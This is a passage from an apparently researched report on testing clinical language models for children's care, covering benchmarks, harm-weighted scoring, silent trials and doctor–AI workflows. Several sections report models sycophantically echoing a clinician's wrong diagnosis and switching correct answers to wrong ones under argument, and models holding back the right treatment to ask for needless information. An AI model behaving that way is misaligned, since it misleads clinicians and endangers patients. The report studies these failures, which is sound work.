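A keyword search scored each answer out of 15. An answer earned 3 points for not matching a list of diagnostic phrases, 5 for including a phrase such as "see a doctor", and 2 for not giving a dose. These add up to 10, the median score for every model. The other 5 points were for expressing uncertainty and recognising emergencies. The search found no answer that recognised an emergency, even though the models had instructions to send emergencies to hospital, but it may have missed such advice. An answer could score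 10 even if it only told the parent of a child struggling to breathe to see a doctor at some point.

Zolfaghari also concludes that a small Llama model, which averaged 10.36 points, was safer than a much larger one, which averaged 9.70. However, 24 of the larger model's requests failed for technical reasons and scored zero, although such failures are a practical problem rather than unsafe advice. Without those requests, the larger model's average would be about 10.5, slightly higher than either small model's.

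Parents who share in decisions also need to understand what doctors write. In Han, Barnes and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (2026), doctors and parents rated GPT-4o mini's summaries of 50 notes from a children's heart intensive care unit. Their ratings of helpfulness differed considerably, so a doctor's approval of a summary does not guarantee that parents will find it helpful.

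### Whether paediatricians accept wrong advice

No known trial has deliberately inserted errors into AI answers to test whether paediatricians follow them. The doctors in the Turin and Barcelona studies made their diagnoses separately from the models, so those studies can't show how often the doctors would have followed wrong answers.

The closest evidence comes from other professions. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The same article describes a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall and more on its advice when it was correct. Paediatricians might behave more like the dermatologists with familiar illnesses and more like the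 nurses with rare ones, but neither study tested this.

How often paediatric staff would get wrong clinical advice from a chatbot also depends on what they ask it. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) examined requests for access to an internal chatbot at Boston Children's Hospital. Among 593 clinicians, 6.2% wanted it mainly for help with clinical decisions and 2.2% mainly for planning treatment. Far more wanted help with administration, records or letters. The data cover planned rather than actual use and end in January 2025, before many of today's medical search tools became popular.

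### No direct test of transfer

No known study tests the same version of a model on both a paediatric benchmark and real children's cases. Such a study would be needed to show that benchmark performance doesn't carry over to real cases.

*Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* (Huang, Tse and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies that had appeared by July 2025 and used real children's records. All of them analysed old records rather than testing a model during clinical work, and only nine reported including children aged five or under. The later Kenyan trial of AI Consult included children in live care, but it had no paediatric benchmark score to compare with its results.

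A few models have been tested on both benchmark questions and real cases, but in separate studies whose results are hard to compare. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 56.9% on PediatricsMQA's text questions and earned 71% of the available points in Turin. Llama 3.1 scored 38.5% on PediatricsMQA, and its predecessor Llama 3 earned 42% of the points in Turin. Gemini was ahead both times, which is slight evidence that the benchmark ranks models sensibly. The doctors in Turin gave partial credit and the models could offer three diagnoses, so the higher scores there don't mean that real cases were easier.

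GPT-5 Mini answered 75.8% of MedQA's paediatric questions correctly and picked the sicker child in 73% of pairs. After the standard correction for guessing, these scores become about 68% (assuming four options per question) and 46%. Part of this apparently large drop may come from the test itself, because many of the pairs were close calls and the "right" answer was the triage staff's own judgement. Even a perfect doctor might have disagreed with them fairly often.

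The Chongqing study came closest to the design needed to measure overfitting directly, because it compared the answers the assistant Xiaoyi gave real families before and after tuning. Wei and colleagues would also have needed to run both versions on a paediatric benchmark.

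## Tests that come closer to patient care

A children's hospital can assess whether a model is ready for its patients with tests that take an afternoon or trials that take more than a year. The short tests examine the model alone, and the hospital can repeat them for every new version. Only the trials show what clinicians do with the model's answers and how patients fare.

### Fresh and private questions

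The easiest way to improve on a public benchmark is to test the model on questions that can't have been in its training data, either by writing new ones regularly or by keeping them secret.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from four online medical communities where verified doctors reply to questions. Language models turn each discussion into a case, check the doctor's advice against published evidence and write a marking scheme from it. The best of 38 models, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%, and 84% of the models did worse on cases posted after their training data ended.

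Contamination would produce such a drop, but so would harder cases or changes in medical advice that a model had not learned about. The scores are also low partly because a model can lose marks for sound advice that differs from what one online doctor wrote.

*LiveClin* (2026) draws on recent case reports and updates its questions twice a year. The best of 26 models got 35.7% of cases right, and senior doctors did better than most of the models. The 35.7% may sound worse than it is because each case has about 4.7 questions. If a case counts only when every answer is right, a model that got 80% of questions right would score about 35%.

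In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) published 30% of their test cases and kept 70% private. To check whether this split would expose a model that had learned the public cases, they gave one model the public cases and expert answers to consult, and fine-tuned a smaller model on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models they were evaluating showed this pattern.

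This partly answers the objection that any published test becomes a target. A gap between public and private scores reveals memorised answers, but not whether a model has learned the style of the marking scheme, because that raises both scores. In NOHARM, general-purpose models improved when the prompt asked for complete recommendations. Private questions stay private only if the companies that run the models don't keep them. Wu and colleagues asked the makers of clinical search tools not to store any data from the test.

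### Altered copies

A model's advice should stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Earlier stress tests shuffled answer options or removed images from exam questions. For each of 100 cases in NOHARM, specialists looked at 20 proposed changes, such as an extra illness in the patient's history, and chose ten that should not affect the advice.

All the models did worse on the 1,000 altered cases, though clinical search tools declined less than general-purpose models. But Wu and colleagues appear to have plotted each model's worst score against the number of versions tested. A worst score can't rise as versions are added, so some decline was certain even if the answers varied only by chance. The difference between the two kinds of tool is better evidence than the decline itself.

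Testing a model on altered copies of a case detects unstable answers but misses consistent mistakes, so a model that gives the same wrong dose for every version would pass.

### Cases with facts missing

Testers can also withhold facts to see whether a model notices. Auger and Scott (2026) ran the simulated headache consultations in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, where models rarely recognised that they had too little information. Sivanathan and colleagues report that models given complete histories identified the diagnosis with 97.5% accuracy. A test that supplied every fact would have missed the problem. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports a similar contrast across 21 models.

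Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, showed three recent models 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the facts in 50 synthetic cases, without telling them how much was missing. In each of these 200 situations, a model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. The main safety measure was

$$\text{unsafe premature decisions} = \frac{\text{wrong diagnoses made before all facts were shown}}{\text{situations with facts missing}}.$$

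At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. When given all the facts, Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen 3.8 asked for more information half the time, even though there was none left.

Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same situations with only two choices, to diagnose or to abstain. These counts follow from their percentages:

| Qwen's result | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or hand over |
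|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

When allowed to ask a question, Qwen lost 27 correct diagnoses and avoided only two wrong ones. It reached the right diagnosis 43.8% of the time after receiving the fact it had asked for and 38.1% of the time after receiving a randomly chosen fact, a difference that could be due to chance.

Qwen was allowed only one question, chosen from a prepared list. Yang and Wu had no answer key for the actions, so they can't say when asking or handing over was the right choice. Other research suggests that the method of questioning matters. Sivanathan and colleagues cite one study in which telling a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by as much as 11.3%. They also cite a study of 13,917 people in which a systematic interview before any diagnosis worked better than letting users lead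 the conversation.

A paediatric version could leave out a child's weight or the colour of a baby's vomit, then count how often the model gave a dose or a diagnosis without asking for the missing detail.

### Scores that count harm

NOHARM addresses a different problem, that ordinary benchmarks penalise a trivial error as much as a deadly one. Wu and colleagues chose ten cases in each of ten specialties from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, and changed details to protect the patients' privacy. They then used language models to generate good and bad actions a doctor might take, and condensed these to 4,249.

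Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9:

- **7 to 9:** the doctor should do it, and leaving it out could cause harm.
- **4 to 6:** the benefit is uncertain.
- **1 to 3:** the doctor should not do it, because it could cause harm.

Ratings at either end of the scale mean severe harm, and an error counts as severe only if all three doctors agreed. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. The score combines two fractions:

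$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{weight of appropriate actions recommended}}{\text{weight of all listed actions recommended}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{weight of appropriate actions recommended}}{\text{weight of all appropriate actions}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Harmful advice lowers precision, and omissions lower recall. For the feverish three-week-old, suppose the doctors decide that omitting the blood culture, the lumbar puncture or the antibiotics could cause severe harm, and omitting the urine test could cause moderate harm. The first three then have a weight of 24 each and the urine test has a weight of 8, for a total of 80. Omitting the urine test lowers recall to 72/80, or 90%, while omitting the antibiotics lowers it to 56/80, or 70%. PEDIASBench would deduct the same number of key points for either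 omission.

The marking scheme handles wrong doses poorly. An answer that names the right drug but the wrong dose earns half credit, so an answer with a tenfold overdose of antibiotics would still score 68/80, or 85%, for recall. The overdose would lower precision only if the scheme listed it as a harmful action.

#### What NOHARM found

Wu and colleagues' main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical search tools. Following the systems' advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study, in which the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases and 76.6% of errors were omissions.

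Omissions are harder for a doctor to catch than other errors. However, these percentages are not injury rates. The marking program often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no action.

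The clinical search tools made the fewest severe errors, but the researchers mostly tested them through an API. When people typed a subset of the cases into the products by hand, the scores were lower wherever both results were available. The two rounds took place at different times, so updates to the tools may explain some of the difference.

None of the ten specialties was paediatrics, so the results say little about which model is safest for children.

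#### Who decides how bad an error is?

The weights of 1, 8 and 24 are easy to dispute. Wu and colleagues chose them because the ranking of the models stayed stable when they changed the weights slightly. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

The ratio would matter if a developer used it to train a model. Under the earlier rule for feverish newborns, a ratio of 24 to 1 means testing any baby whose risk of infection is above 4%, while at 100 to 1 the threshold is about 1%. A baby with a 2% risk would go home untested at 24 to 1 but be tested at 100 to 1. Ordinary accuracy also implies a ratio, 1 to 1, because it gives every error the same weight, and that ratio is harder to defend.

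Some developers want language models to judge harm, which would be much cheaper than paying specialists. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a finding by Nasser that different models hardly agreed on absolute scores, with agreement of about 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper proposes having a panel of models do the scoring. This can average out random differences between the models but can't correct a mistake they all make.

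NOHARM also uses a language model to mark answers. The model's agreement with doctors (0.80) was about the same as doctors' agreement with each other (0.78 on a similar scale). Its task was easier because specialists had already rated how harmful each action was, so it only had to identify those actions in an answer.

### Simulated clinics

In a simulated clinic, the model has to question a patient played by an actor or another language model. This can expose poor history-taking, which a written case can't.

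AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google, matched or beat primary care doctors on most measures in text conversations with trained actors. Sivanathan and colleagues object that an actor reciting a case differs from a patient who doesn't know which facts matter. AMIE's developers later tried it with 100 real patients before urgent care appointments, but clinic staff had excluded emergencies and a physician supervised every conversation.

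Simulations that use only language models are cheaper, but a more serious problem is that they can miss gaps that all the models share. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), one model plays the patient, another plays the doctor and two more judge the conversation. A newborn with a serious infection may be unusually cold instead of feverish. If none of the models accounts for this, the simulated baby will never be cold, the simulated doctor will never be tested on it, and the judges will not deduct marks for the omission.

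Sivanathan and colleagues reply that researchers should validate a simulator before trusting it, in three steps:

1. Clinicians should be unable to tell its conversations from real ones.
2. Rare and dangerous illnesses should appear as often, and in as many forms, as they do in real patients.
3. A model's results in the simulator should predict its results with real patients.

The last step is the hardest. In the British study of members of the public, simulated patients' results poorly predicted those of real participants. Until a simulator passes all three steps, a poor result is a reason to reject a model, but a good result is not enough to approve one.

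### Real records

Old hospital records can test whether a model copes with abbreviations, contradictions and gaps. A large set of records can also reveal errors that affect one age group, such as GPT-5-mini's bias towards infants in the Californian triage study. That bias would probably not have shown up in a few hundred exam questions.

A test that uses real cases can still be too easy, depending on which cases researchers count. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous system for online primary care, in which the system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 visits. That figure covers only visits where the system's confidence passed a preset threshold. In the excluded visits, the diagnoses matched 87.0% of the time. The study also favoured visits about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, so it left out many of the patients who would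 benefit most from a second opinion.

An old record also contains only the questions that staff asked and the tests they ordered. If a model recommends a scan that nobody performed, the record can't show what the scan would have found.

### Silent trials

A silent trial uses current patients, so it can detect problems in a hospital's own equipment and data. The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto runs silent trials of AI models after development and before clinicians use them.

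*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that revealed a serious failure in a model. The model, which was not a language model, used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to estimate which kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a blocked kidney a higher score than an unblocked one, was 0.90 on images held back from the original data.

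From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model silently on new patients. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney as blocked.

The researchers first noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format, as the model had been trained on processed JPEG images and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the AUC to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial with 202 patients.

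Even then, four in five of the model's warnings were false alarms. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 54%, so it caught about 73 of 75 blocked kidneys but also flagged about 293 of 636 unblocked ones.

Silent trials suit software that reads the record by itself, as Penda's AI Consult does. They suit chatbots less well, because a doctor has to type a question and can't ask a follow-up without seeing the reply.

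Standards for silent trials are also weak. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the model's output against what was wrong with the patients. The review found no formal guidelines for running such trials. Its corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, calls this gap "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international group, Project CANAIRI, is now writing guidance. Melissa McCradden, who leads the group and also worked on the SickKids trial, told the eye-care magazine mivision that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

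### Testing the clinician and the model together

None of the tests described so far can measure over-reliance, because no clinician acts on the answers. In the simple model of team accuracy, they estimate how often the AI is right (*p*), but not how often clinicians accept right advice (*a*) or wrong advice (*w*). One hospital could therefore gain accuracy while another lost it, even if both used the same AI with the same *p*.

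Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but these still scored lower than the plans of many AI systems working alone. The physicians often under-relied on GPT-5.4, leaving out good recommendations it had given them.

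The researchers calculated that if the physicians had added every GPT-5.4 recommendation to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 alone. This is more convincing than the 94.3% from the Barcelona study of children's cases, because it includes the AI's bad recommendations as well as its good ones. But NOHARM's score rewards complete lists, so it may favour a plan that is too long to carry out.

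To measure over-reliance, researchers also need to know which advice was wrong. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. The study says that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified such errors. If the 6.5% counts only the fabrications those cardiologists noticed, it leaves out any they missed. Planting known errors in the AI's advice solves this problem, though it is ethical only with invented patients or old cases.

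#### What such a test should report

A useful report would give at least three results:

- how often clinicians accepted right advice;
- how often they accepted wrong advice;
- how accurate their final decisions were, with and without the AI.

A test should report each result separately for newborns, infants, older children and adolescents, with a confidence interval. Some clinicians should work without seeing the AI's advice, as in the Spanish study of simulated consultations, so that researchers can subtract the mistakes clinicians would have made anyway.

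Separate results for each age group require many cases. To estimate *w* to within *d* either way, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times w(1-w)}{d^2}$$

pieces of wrong advice. If *w* is around 50% and they want to be within 10 percentage points, that is 96 for newborns alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they would need about 960 newborn cases to see that many errors. By planting errors in half the cases, they would need only 192. Either number would have to be higher in practice, because decisions by the same clinician tend to resemble one another.

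However, planted errors make the final accuracy misleading. The clinician in the earlier illustration was right 75% of the time alone and about 91% of the time with a good AI. If she behaved the same way in a trial with planted errors in half the cases, her accuracy would be 64%, and the AI would seem harmful. A hospital therefore needs a silent trial to measure the AI's error rate and a seeded-error trial to measure how clinicians respond. An estimate that combines the two may still be too optimistic, because clinicians who see many planted errors may become warier than they would be at work.

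### Trials with patient outcomes

Only a trial that follows patients can show whether they benefit. Such a trial can detect when a tool improves records but not outcomes. In Kenya, for example, AI Consult led to better notes but no significant difference in treatment failure. But trials can easily miss rare harms, and a disappointing result doesn't show whether the advice was poor or clinicians ignored it.

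These tests are also slow. Agweyu and colleagues finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. By then, much newer models had replaced the one they tested. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) warns that rapid changes in models may limit how long any single study stays relevant.

One reply is to save trials for the models most likely to help. *AI as an intervention* recommends first running silent trials, which are cheaper, and off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past treatment to estimate what would have happened if clinicians had followed the model. Automated tests can also keep up with new versions. In Zhang and colleagues' cancer benchmark, one program can generate new questions whenever the treatment guidelines change, and another marks the answers without using a language model.

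A trial's results may also remain useful after the model it tested is replaced, because clinicians' habits, such as how often they check a citation, probably change more slowly than the software does. A hospital could combine older estimates of *a* and *w* with a new model's error rate, but it would have to measure *a* and *w* again if the new model's advice were more persuasive or displayed differently.

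### How few studies get this far

Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, reviewed 519 evaluations and found that only 5% used data from real patient care. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports from the same review that 95.4% of the studies measured accuracy, 15.8% fairness, 4.6% readiness for use and 1.2% calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). It describes the 95.4% as looking "exclusively" at accuracy, which can't be right because the percentages add up to more than 100.

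Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, used language models to help sort 4,609 studies published from January 2022 to September 2025:

| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
| Real patient data in a prospective randomised trial | 19 | 0.4% |

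The last row is part of the one above it. The two reviews covered different periods and may have defined real patient data differently, so the rise from 5% to 23% doesn't necessarily mean research has become more realistic. At least a quarter of the studies Chen and colleagues found had a sample size below 30, which would be too small to give separate results for several age groups.

Reporting standards make the better studies easier to judge. DECIDE-AI is guidance for early studies of decision support in live clinical use. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, it was designed to account for products that change during the study, the way people and AI share the work, and the need to monitor safety. A hospital can't apply a result without knowing which version clinicians used and how its advice reached them. But full reporting doesn't make a study sound. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating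 Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* treats completeness of reporting as separate from risk of bias and from applicability to other patients.

Studies also need to measure the same things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled research on clinicians working with these models and judged the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. They call for preregistered trials at several hospitals, with a shared set of outcomes that puts safety and errors first. Qazi and colleagues' trial in Pakistan scores diagnostic reasoning, while NOHARM scores treatment plans against a weighted list, so researchers cannot combine the two scores into a single estimate of how often doctors accept wrong advice.

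## Workflows that keep the clinician's judgement independent

In a 2023 trial, giving physicians a model that diagnosed better than they did barely improved their scores. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work through written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

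The 16 points are uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 30, because they come from three runs through six cases. The marking scheme also favoured thorough writing. Of the 19 points for each case, 12 were for findings that supported or opposed three possible diagnoses and only four were for the final diagnosis and next steps, so a hurried doctor could name the right disease and still lose marks for listing too few findings.

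Goh and colleagues suspected that prompt wording mattered. They had refined their own prompt, while the physicians wrote theirs without training. In a later trial by Goh's group, described in *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 did score higher on decisions about patient care, although they took longer. But training did not fully protect physicians in the Qazi trial from bad advice, so researchers have also tried changing the workflow, especially the order in which the doctor and the model see each other's answers.

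### The Everett trial

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh's cases and marking scheme with 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They gave GPT-4 instructions to analyse each case independently, set its answers beside the physician's, point out where they differed and criticise each diagnosis. The physicians used it in one of two ways:

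- **AI first:** 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before giving their own.
- **AI second:** 43 physicians answered with conventional resources, pasted in the case along with their answers, and then revised or kept them.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both workflows beat conventional resources, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The 3-point difference between the two workflows could be due to chance, as the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

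The 75% is the AI-second group's score on its own first answers. No group took a second look without the AI, so rethinking the case may account for part of that group's gain. The AI also made some answers worse. The group's marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by one point.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement on Goh's result. A simpler possible explanation is that a facilitator showed every physician how to paste in the whole case, so the model nearly always had all the facts. These physicians also had more experience with chatbots than Goh's. The trial can't separate these explanations. It also can't show how much the side-by-side comparison added, because both groups could see it.

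### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Asking a doctor to commit to an answer first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, particularly among participants less inclined towards effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective versions also tend to annoy people. A busy doctor could enter a cursory guess, such as "viral?", just to get past the step.

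The Everett trial may favour showing the model's answer first only because the model was usually right and the researchers planted no errors. If doctors who see the model's answer first are more likely to accept it, whether right or wrong, that order will look best with an accurate model and worst with a poor one. Only a trial that tests both orders with planted errors could show how much protection doctors get from committing to their own answer first.

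A clinician's recorded first answer is useful even if it doesn't affect the final one, because comparing the two shows what the AI changed. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read cases both with and without an AI's prediction. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI, so the pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it in only 12. Without the unassisted readings, all 93 would look like over-reliance, or 78% of the readings where the AI was wrong.

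Those 12 readings still matter because at most 39 of the 120 could have been right without the AI. Its wrong predictions therefore changed at least three in ten of those answers from right to wrong. Across the whole trial, 477 readings went from wrong to right with the AI's help.

Patients may also prefer the doctor to assess the case before seeing the AI's output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 570 members of the German public to imagine eye consultations. Participants trusted decisions less when an AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features of an image. They did not show this difference when the doctor had assessed the image before looking at the AI's output. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly. Participants were imagining their own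 care, and parents might judge a child's care differently.

### Keeping the clinician's answer from the model

The AI-second workflow protects the doctor from the model's influence, but the doctor's answers can still influence the model. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases for overlap between the two sets of answers. GPT-4 had instructions to disregard the physician's answers, yet its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases.

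In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of eight models the same 61 published cases with and without a clinician's opinion. When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. An expert's list, which contained the right diagnosis, improved the models' results by 20.4 points, but some of that improvement was probably copying.

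If a doctor tells a chatbot that a feverish baby probably has a virus and asks whether it agrees, a "yes" is weak evidence because the model is partly repeating her opinion. She may mistake the answer for a second opinion that confirms her own.

When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning, three models recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost, but the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations. Another safeguard was to run each case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

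For models that readily agree with the user, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before entering the clinician's. The clinician can still commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer. She can write her diagnosis in the record while the model works from the history and examination alone, and the software can then show both answers together.

### Comparing the two answers

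A comparison is most useful when the answers are independent, because a disagreement then shows that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose a doctor is right about 750 of 1,000 patients, a model is right about 800, and their errors are unrelated. Exactly one of them will be right about 350 patients, and neither will be right about 50. Now suppose the model sees the doctor's answer first and, in half the cases where it would have corrected her, repeats her mistake instead:

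| | Independent answers | Model sees the doctor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 600 |
| Only one right | 350 | 250 |
| Neither right | 50 | 150 |

The comparison can't detect the errors in 100 more patients, but it produces fewer disagreements, which might look like an improvement. Real errors are usually related, so even a careful comparison will miss more than 50.

The doctor then has to decide which answer is right, and arguing with the model may not help. Lopez and colleagues challenged models with arguments for both right and wrong diagnoses. GPT-4o changed a wrong answer to the right one every time, but it also changed a right answer to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time, so the change told the clinician almost nothing about which answer was correct. GPT-5 with reasoning enabled rarely accepted arguments for a wrong diagnosis, but it accepted arguments for the right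 one only about a quarter of the time. Checking a guideline, ordering another test or asking a colleague is a better way to settle the disagreement.

### Alerts, confidence and sources

Background checking lets clinicians form their own judgement first without an extra step. AI Consult uses traffic-light alerts to comment on notes the clinician has already written. But the model reads the clinician's plan along with the patient's symptoms, so the plan may influence its advice. This could help explain why it sometimes endorsed mistakes already in the notes, especially since it runs on GPT-4o, the model most affected by misleading opinions in Lopez's experiments. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a developer could do so by comparing the model's advice with and without the plan.

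A green tick can also mislead, because it may mean that the plan is sound or that the model missed a problem. For a child whose weight is missing from the record, a label such as "dose not checked" would be safer than a tick.

Showing the model's confidence could help doctors see when to be careful. *SimClinician* (2025) notes that clinicians override advice at different rates depending on whether the software states it as a fact or as a probability. The probability must also be right for the patient. One that is accurate for adults may be far too high for newborns.

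The doctor's own confidence matters too. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, ran a randomised trial with 76 physicians from neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics. Each diagnosed five cases using either internet search alone or search plus RaDaR, a model built for rare diseases. RaDaR raised accuracy from 28% to 49%. But physicians were highly confident in 65.9% of their wrong answers with RaDaR, compared with 27.1% without it. Per 100 cases, that means:

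| | Search alone | Search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 72 | 51 |
| Wrong diagnoses held with high confidence | 20 | 33 |

The physicians made fewer mistakes but more confident ones, and a confident doctor is less likely to order another test or ask a specialist.

Links to sources help only if they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link that opens the relevant paragraph of a guideline and shows the age range it covers might meet that condition, but a link that opens a 90-page guideline does not. Answers based on good sources can still be wrong. The assistant tested by Cusacovich and colleagues drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines and still made wrong suggestions.

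### Models that pass the case to a person

A model can also abstain and refer the case to a clinician. This works only if it can pick out the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 paediatric cases wrong, but it refers 200 of them to a paediatrician. If it chooses those 200 at random, it will be wrong about 10% of the rest. If the 200 include 60 of its errors, it will be wrong about only 5% of the rest, but the paediatrician will also review 140 cases that the model would have got right.

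Current models sometimes act too soon and sometimes hold back when they should act. In the cancer benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted too soon on about 21% of the guideline items, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. Holding back was most common in cautious models. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the model mentioned the right next step in its reasoning but did not choose it in its final answer. Often it listed the right treatment and then asked for more information.

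Zhang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, but that may not explain all of it. A model that lists four treatments may include the right one without being able to identify it. The paper also first describes its 920 items with several permitted treatments as choices that a model must make, but later as cases in which it should ask for more information. If the second description is correct, some of the hesitation was appropriate.

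A hospital couldn't assume that a case was safe just because its models agreed, since all nine models failed on many of the same items. Referring only the cases on which models disagree could therefore miss the errors they share. One of the nine items that every model got completely wrong concerned acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in children, and the correct answer depended on recognising that the patient belonged on a different guideline pathway. One item is weak evidence about paediatric cancer, but it shows why a model may not refer a case when it should. The model can't detect that it is using the wrong guideline unless it checks whether another one might apply.

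A referral can also pass on the model's mistake. If the message to the paediatrician begins with "probable viral infection", she will have the same trouble keeping an open mind as the first doctor. She should get the child's history and findings first and the model's opinion later.

### The case against letting clinicians override

All of these workflows assume that a clinician's judgement improves the final decision. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues dispute this in a 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who correct it will probably make care worse.

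Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results significantly worse. The article also cites a review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. One reason may be that people, especially experts, often reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate.

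The simple model of team accuracy shows when this argument holds. Compared with always following the AI,

$$\text{gain from overrides} = (1-p)(1-w)h - p(1-a)(1-h).$$

The first term counts wrong advice that the clinician rejects and corrects. The second counts right advice that she rejects in favour of a wrong answer. Take the earlier clinician, who is right 75% of the time alone and accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice:

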